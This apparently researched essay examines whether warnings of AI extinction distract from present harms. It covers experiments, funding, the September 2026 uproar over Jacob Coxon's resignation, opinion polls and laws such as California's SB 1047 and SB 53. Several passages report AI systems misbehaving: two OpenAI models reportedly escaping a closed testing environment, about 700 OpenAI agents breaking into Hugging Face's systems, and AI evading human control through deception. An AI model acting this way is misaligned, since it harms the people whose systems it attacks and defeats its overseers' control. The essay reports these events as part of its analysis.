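| How significant would they be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |

The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After the correction, the only clear result in the table is a small rise in concern.

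The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the larger June experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so the experiments don't rule out an effect in Britain.

In the June experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the two about equally significant if they occurred. The equal ratings are odd if taken literally, since the end of humanity would be worse than a wave of job losses. Perhaps participants found extinction too abstract to rate, or gave a high number to anything that sounded bad.

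Participants also saw only five headlines on one occasion. Someone who had read about extinction every week for a year might react differently, and the experiments can't show whether even the small effects last. The rating scales are a bigger problem, because a participant can give both extinction and bias eight out of ten without having to choose which to spend a free evening campaigning about. A better test would ask people to divide £10 between charities working on the two problems, after showing some of the participants alarming headlines for months. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

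The evidence now indicates that reading a frightening article about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or jobs. No one yet knows whether years of such articles change what people do.

### What governments and the press discuss

Present harms got plenty of attention in 2023, according to data that Erich Grunewald collected late that year. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side, also cited President Biden's October executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. He argued that the order would have neglected present harms if the spring's warnings had crowded them out. Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed the errors of face-analysis programs and feared that talk of extinction would divert lawmakers, called the order "quite comprehensive".

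Grunewald also looked at Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, Gebru and the AI Now Institute. Interest in 11 was higher after the warnings than between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. When he tried to separate the effect of the warnings from general excitement about AI, only four topics showed an effect clearly different from zero. Searches for Bender and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in existential risk, and searches for copyright and "AI ethics" seemed to fall. He admitted that his statistical model was too simple to prove much.

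Interest in a present harm can also grow while its share of public attention shrinks, as would happen if searches about AI doubled while searches about bias rose by half. Several critics of the industry, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during the uproar. They probably won part of that audience by attacking the doomers, and some of the new followers may have been more interested in that dispute than in present harms such as wage theft.

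Swoboda and colleagues divided the distraction argument into four supposed effects of warnings of extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the warnings had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

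They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives in other industries have dominated policy too, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, though he signed a milder safety law the following year.

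Swoboda and colleagues' reasoning about causes misses part of the complaint, because executives can use the warnings to change the subject even if the warnings didn't make them powerful. Their conclusion also relies on Grunewald's data, so the two analyses are not independent evidence. They concede that the warnings may cause some distraction.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers document and the speculative risks governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers, nearly all published between 2018 and mid-2023, and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, affecting individuals, society and the natural world. They criticise two international initiatives of 2023, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process of the G7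 group of rich countries, for concentrating on technical safety and catastrophe.

Their review shows that researchers had documented many harms, but it doesn't measure how much time either initiative gave to those harms. The summit fits their description. Of its four round tables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the summit had the attention of heads of government and reporters. The Hiroshima process fits less well, since its code of conduct for developers lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy alongside biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

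Governments and companies were also neglecting some of these harms before they had heard much about extinction. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared ethical guidelines for AI and reported that none discussed existential threats, though the Asilomar principles mentioned them in passing. Almost none dealt with AI's hidden social and ecological harms, such as low wages and poor working conditions, and fear of extinction can't explain that omission.

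Since then the doomers have gained access to officials. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for AI. But appointing an adviser on catastrophe doesn't have to displace one on discrimination. Extinction did take up space on the summit's agenda, while the American order and the news counts described earlier suggest that present harms kept their place elsewhere. To settle the question, someone would have to classify what was on many governments' agendas before and after 2023 and estimate what would have been there without the warnings.

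### Money and expertise

The claim about money is plausible, because a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. Work on AI risk also attracts far more private money than the small organisations that study present harms. But those organisations' main donors kept funding them in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had promised the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it promised $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say how quickly they would spend it.

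These grants, which Grunewald also collected, came a few months after the warnings, and foundations often take that long to approve a single payment. They don't show how much the organisations received in later years, or how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The doomers' largest donors come from effective altruism. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never worried about AI, their foundation would probably have spent more on malaria or farm animals, not on algorithmic discrimination. People who care about malaria may therefore have a stronger complaint about lost funding than people who study bias.

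There is less evidence on whether work on extinction risk draws expertise away from present harms. A talented student who spends five years trying to make superintelligence safe can't spend them investigating welfare software, but nobody seems to have established what such students would otherwise have done. Some would have worked on advertising at Google. Researchers could compare the careers of people who narrowly won AI safety fellowships with those of people who narrowly missed them, or check whether officials hired to work on catastrophic risks replaced colleagues who worked on civil rights.

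Companies have cut work on both present harms and extinction risk. Microsoft laid off an ethics team in early 2023, before the pause letter appeared, and OpenAI disbanded its team on controlling superintelligence in May 2024. In both cases, the rush to release products is a more likely cause than competition between the two fields.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) still treats the effects of extinction talk on funding, expertise and regulators as open questions. The records for 2023 contradict the claim that money for present harms collapsed, but they don't rule out slower losses. Both sides are guessing about the effect on expertise.

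### Present harms that add to existential risk

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and extinction because they think one can lead to the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the idea of a risk factor from Toby Ord. A risk factor wouldn't end humanity by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

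Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can work the same way without ever becoming AGI. Fear of losing a race with China may persuade American developers to take fewer precautions. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, and false information makes it harder for a country to agree on a response to an emergency. They also describe how, in 2021, Facebook blocked Australian news from its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine after Australia proposed to make both companies pay for news. If a government has trouble making technology companies pay for news, it may find it even harder to stop one from training a dangerous model.

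These connections are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis and don't estimate how strong they are. Someone could argue that almost any social problem is a risk factor for extinction, and the idea would then be no help in setting priorities. It could also lead people to treat present harms as important only because they might lead to larger ones. A man arrested because of a faulty face match deserves justice even if his case makes no difference to humanity's survival.

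Many people on both sides have moved towards the view that present harms and future risks both deserve attention. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Bengio, Hinton and others listed large-scale social harms alongside misuse and loss of control in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). According to VentureBeat, Gebru signed a 2023 statement against AI harms with Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser. Nelson's working group said that present harms and uncertain future dangers both needed urgent attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp criticised talk of superintelligence but said they also took long-term risks seriously.

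Rules that make companies disclose how they train their models, report accidents and pay for the damage they cause would help with both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. The two concerns will still sometimes compete for resources. A regulator with ten engineers has to decide how many will check whether a model discriminates against job applicants and how many will check whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

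## Why did the same warning cause an uproar in 2026?

Warnings of extinction had competed for attention with other complaints about AI for years. In September 2026, one of them reached a far larger audience when Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023 without causing such an uproar.

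### The warnings before Coxon's

Lichtenberg's list begins with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned. Leike wrote on X that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning in a post that "the world is in peril". After 48 hours the post had about a million views and 5,000 reposts.

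In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a closed testing environment. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had spoken up as they left, the signatories still worked for the companies they were worried about.

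View counts measure reach only crudely, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen and one person can account for several. Lichtenberg is therefore wrong to treat Coxon's 100 million views as 100 million accounts. His article is also the only source here for Leike's and Sharma's figures, and according to a disclosure in it, Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research. Still, Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and roughly 100 times as many as Sharma's, and repeat views are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

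### The week of Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked on training models at OpenAI and then spent four months at Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had quit, giving up his shares. He wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself.

Companies normally ignore such posts or play them down, but the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and added his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In support, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years, and another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate". According to Axios, Paul Christiano,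 who joined OpenAI's board that same Wednesday, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

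Other politicians were unmoved. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The House had only four sitting days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The AI bill that Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled for a vote the following week was about data centres. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog.

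The story grew over the weekend. Coxon told the BBC that former colleagues were frightened and that some had looked at property in the countryside. Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down. By the following Wednesday, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wanted to "pump the brakes" until Congress had put rules in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

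### Was it the summer's incidents?

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Coxon's post came less than two weeks later. Kommersant's *63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on American opinion, gives the attack as one reason for the alarm.

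The uproar did not come in July, when people learned of the attack, or in late August, when they learned how many agents had been involved, so the news alone probably doesn't explain it. "Pacing the Frontier" also got much less attention than Coxon did, even though news of the attack supported its case. The attack probably mattered because it removed an objection. In 2024 a sceptic could say that no AI had ever escaped its developers' control and harmed anyone else. By September 2026 that was no longer true, so Coxon's readers had less to imagine than Leike's had.

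### Was it anger about data centres and jobs?

Lichtenberg argues that the warning caused an uproar because the public was already angry. He cites three organisations that tracked opinion on data centres and found that it shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, but that summer they moved to pause or restrict it.

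Money seems to matter a great deal to opponents of data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre nearby. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. When asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

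People had also soured on AI more generally. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) links much of young adults' growing concern to jobs.

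If public anger explains the uproar, a warning should have failed before the spring of 2026 and succeeded afterwards. Leike's and Coxon's posts fit. Sharma's came just as opinion was turning, so it could count either way. The July letter doesn't fit, because the public was already angry by then. If anger is the explanation, the people who oppose data centres should also be the same people who fear extinction. Talking Points Memo doubts this, and describes the two as distinct channels of opposition to the same industry. A pollster could check by asking the same people about both and publishing how the answers overlap.

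### Was it Hubinger?

Axios thought Hubinger's reply made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive". A departing employee might be bitter, mistaken or looking for attention, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, had nothing obvious to gain, and led work on the problem he said the company couldn't yet solve. If Axios was right, views of Coxon's post should have risen sharply after Hubinger replied on 9 September. X could confirm this by publishing hourly view counts.

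But more than 1,100 serving employees had signed the July letter, several of them far better known than Hubinger. Their request, "Support tools for deliberately pacing AI development," was hard to get excited about, because a reader has to know quite a lot to see why anyone would make it. Leike had called it inherently dangerous to build machines smarter than people, but his best-remembered line was a complaint about his employer's priorities. Sharma's warning of peril was vague. Coxon and Hubinger said that AI might kill everyone and said when, and Hubinger also gave a number. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but an ordinary reader could easily have taken Leike's for a dispute about office politics.

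### Was it luck?

Coxon's post may have set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time someone repeats it. Lichtenberg describes a related process, the information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own judgment and copy others.

Suppose people see a warning one after another. Each has a private hunch about whether it is sound, which is right two times in three, and can see whether the people before them shared it. If the first two share it, the third should share it too, even if her own hunch is that it's unsound, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after him. Thousands of people may therefore share the warning without adding any evidence. If the warning is unsound, there is a one in nine chance (⅓ × ⅓) that the first two people both have mistaken hunches and start this chain of sharing.

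If the uproar was a cascade, we should therefore expect similar warnings to fare very differently for trivial reasons, such as who happened to see them first. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave thousands of people songs by unknown bands, and let eight separate groups see what their own members were downloading. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a middling song could top the list in one group and sink in another. Coxon's post may likewise have been a middling warning that got lucky, though nobody can rerun September 2026 to find out.

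The cascade explanation is hard to refute, since it can account for any warning that spreads and any that doesn't. It does make one prediction that could prove false, which is that expressed fear should drop once people stop repeating the claim. It can also be true alongside the other explanations, because a warning spreads more easily when the public is already angry.

The July letter is the most useful case for deciding between these explanations. It came soon after an incident, when the public was angry, and had the support of far more serving staff than Coxon had, but it caused no uproar. It lacked a blunt sentence that anyone could repeat, a person whose story reporters could tell, and perhaps luck. These differences probably explain why the uproar came in September rather than July, while the public anger and the incidents help to explain why it came in 2026 rather than 2024. With only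 one uproar to study, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

### What the polls asked

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of an online poll of 2,064 American adults, held from 13 to 15 September. Politico commissioned the poll from Public First, a London research firm (not the American political group of the same name). 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters.

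Many headlines correctly gave the 63% as the share who think AI could end humanity, but far fewer expect it to. The 17% are more surprising, since they are more pessimistic than almost every AI researcher. They probably include some people who are pessimistic about everything.

Earlier polls found quite different levels of fear, largely because they asked different questions. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that figure and writes that belief then "rose on cue" to 63% after Coxon's post. But the 63% includes people who saw a moderate risk, which is different from thinking the outcome likely, so the two figures can't show a rise.

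The Yahoo poll also shows how loosely people hold these opinions. 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while 61%, according to Android Central, thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents agreed with both. A few may have believed that AI could escape human control without becoming smarter than people, but more of them probably took "somewhat likely" to mean "maybe" and chose it both times.

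YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", which allows a fairer comparison. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, and YouGov found it rising again in 2025. It was 45% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026. Five months before Coxon resigned, then, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been three years earlier, so a record level of fear does not explain the uproar.

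General opinions of AI hardly moved afterwards either. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an October AP-NORC poll. Small differences between these figures mean little because they come from different pollsters. Quinnipiac's results are better evidence of change because it asked the same question twice. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), and in late September 53% did. The uproar seems to have changed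 what people talked about much more than what they thought of AI.

### Pause, slow down or ban?

In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% didn't know. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

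A pause looks less popular when people can choose something milder, so campaigners for and against one could both cite accurate polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options. Some 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

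The closest thing to a poll on banning superintelligence was a survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September by Bryson Gillette, a public relations firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Voters who oppose building such AI don't necessarily want to outlaw it.

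Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents that act on their own. So although 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, many of them may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments, which is a different fear from Hubinger's.

### Where extinction ranks

The YouGov survey of spring 2026 asked about other worries in the same way, though each person saw only some of them.

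| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Erosion of privacy | 54% | 27% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 28% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

In this survey, people were three and a half times as likely to be very concerned about deepfakes as about extinction. In a separate YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race and 84% were concerned about misinformation.

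Even as a possible cause of human extinction, AI ranks behind several other causes in public opinion. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, an asteroid 22%, AI 16% and the death of the bees 11%.

The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and included AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore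 hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a priority.

This poll predates the summer's events, so the 6% may have grown since. SmarterArticles cites AI's absence from the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey as another sign of indifference, but Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not pick AI.

### Why do frightened people keep using it?

In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In the YouGov survey of spring 2026, 37% of Americans used AI at least once a week and 26% never used it. Many people must both fear AI and use it, which can make their answers to pollsters look insincere.

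Using a chatbot is consistent with fearing extinction, though. Cancelling one subscription doesn't change whether someone builds a superintelligence, since the company has millions of other customers. People who worry about the climate still drive to work for the same reason. Some workers also have to use AI because their employer pays for it and expects them to. A chatbot that drafts emails also isn't the machine Hubinger fears, even if the same company might build both.

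Ignorance about AI isn't a good explanation either. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

Futility doesn't explain The Argument's result, however, because telling a pollster that AI is one of your top two issues takes almost no effort, and almost nobody did. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly in a crisis. He compares it with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Some voters may also think politicians can do nothing about AI, or may have meant "maybe" when they said extinction was likely. Pollsters could separate these groups by asking people what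 odds of extinction they would give, and what they would pay each year to halve them.

### The message that was supposed to fail

Campaigners had tested warnings of extinction the previous autumn, with discouraging results. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI risk, and the paper treats extinction as a serious danger.

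The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. Unlike ordinary rating scales, this method forces people to choose between dangers.

Jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they pay more attention to things that affect their own lives.

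Less than a year later, a warning of extinction reached more people than any campaign about jobs could be expected to reach. This doesn't refute the study, because view counts measure attention and the study measured willingness to act. Comparing six messages also means that one must come last, even if all six would move people. And the study's messages weren't attributed to anyone in particular, while the September warnings came from people who had worked on the technology. A better test would repeat the study with Hubinger's sentence and his job title next to it.

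The paper also noted that officials and interest groups mostly decide policy on issues the public doesn't care much about. That describes September quite well. Dozens of members of Congress reacted within days, and a month later SmarterArticles still found no boycott, mass petition or bloc of single-issue voters.

The protest movement had always been small. In September 2025 one man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. On 28 February 2026 two campaign groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to SmarterArticles, about 300 people came, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest yet. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said each of the group's protests was bigger than the last.

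Opponents of data centres have achieved far more. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. These campaigners oppose construction at a specific site, and their local council can refuse permission for it. People who fear superintelligence depend instead on national governments and the companies themselves.

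## What has the fear changed in law and in the laboratories?

Governments first met to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that such systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. The declaration named problems of control as well as misuse, but it didn't mention extinction and imposed no obligations. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit, also hoped to make Britain a centre of the industry.

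Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They can test a model before its release only if the company agrees, and they cannot block the release.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4, and to share their safety test results. It named three dangers of such models: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. Biden's deputy chief of staff said the president had also found more to worry about in the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which an AI goes rogue. But much of the order dealt with present harms.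 Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The European Union's AI Act has lasted longer. The Commission proposed it in 2021 to regulate uses such as hiring and policing, and after ChatGPT's release, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists those risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, and can order it to withdraw a model. Consumer protection and unease about American companies also motivated the Act, but its rules on loss of control owe a good deal to the fear.

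### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made AI companies answer for catastrophes. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

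- write a safety plan, follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms"
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- protect employees who raised concerns

Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on vital infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, and comparable crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill therefore covered both misuse and loss of control, though its threshold for harm was far below extinction. If a company's negligence led to harm, the state could have sued it for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

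OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked the governor to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also criticised it. The companies disliked the liability, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Washington. Academics feared that Meta would stop giving its models away, since a developer can't control what strangers do with a copy. Some investors told founders they could go to prison, because an early version of the bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's safety.

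Wiener removed the perjury clause and limited the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Hinton, Bengio, Russell, more than 100 employees of AI companies and the actors' union supported the bill. Musk did too, although it would probably have covered his company.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. He argued that a small model running part of the electricity grid could be more dangerous than a huge one answering customers' questions, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom had a point about small models, but the bill's supporters worried about abilities that nobody had yet discovered, which are most likely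 to appear first in the largest models. The size limit also spared the start-ups that opponents said they were defending.

Bareis and colleagues make a different complaint. They report critics' view that such proposals steer American policy away from immediate problems, and quote a description of the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That description was fair in early 2024, but a year later at least one company had probably trained a model above the bill's computing threshold.

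### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose an alternative. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety work, and Wiener wrote a new bill based on that recommendation. Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | yes, with a duty to take reasonable care | yes, and the company must publish it |
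| Ability to shut the model down | yes | no |
| Outside audit | every year | no |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.002% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, so the law relies mostly on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment.

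SB 53 also lets each company write its own standards and then holds the company to them, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

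### The reversal of 2025

Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The meeting was a successor to the Bletchley summit, but its organisers had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the title. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing declaration.

Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept working on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although its new name suggested a retreat from fears of catastrophe. The government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so people worried about present harms lost the most. The American institute has changed its name twice. According to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation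 and Standards for Super Intelligence.

With little federal AI law to repeal, opponents of regulation targeted state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a clause that would stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would help China win the AI race. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Child-safety groups, musicians and state attorneys general had campaigned against it, mostly because of chatbots that harm children and software that copies singers' voices. Fear of extinction therefore played little part in the AI industry's largest federal defeat up to then, although Dario Amodei had also publicly opposed the clause. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress could override them all.

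In September 2026 Senate negotiators tried to reach a compromise with a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The day Stan's article was published, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on a federal law that year was almost unimaginable.

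### State laws and a voluntary accord

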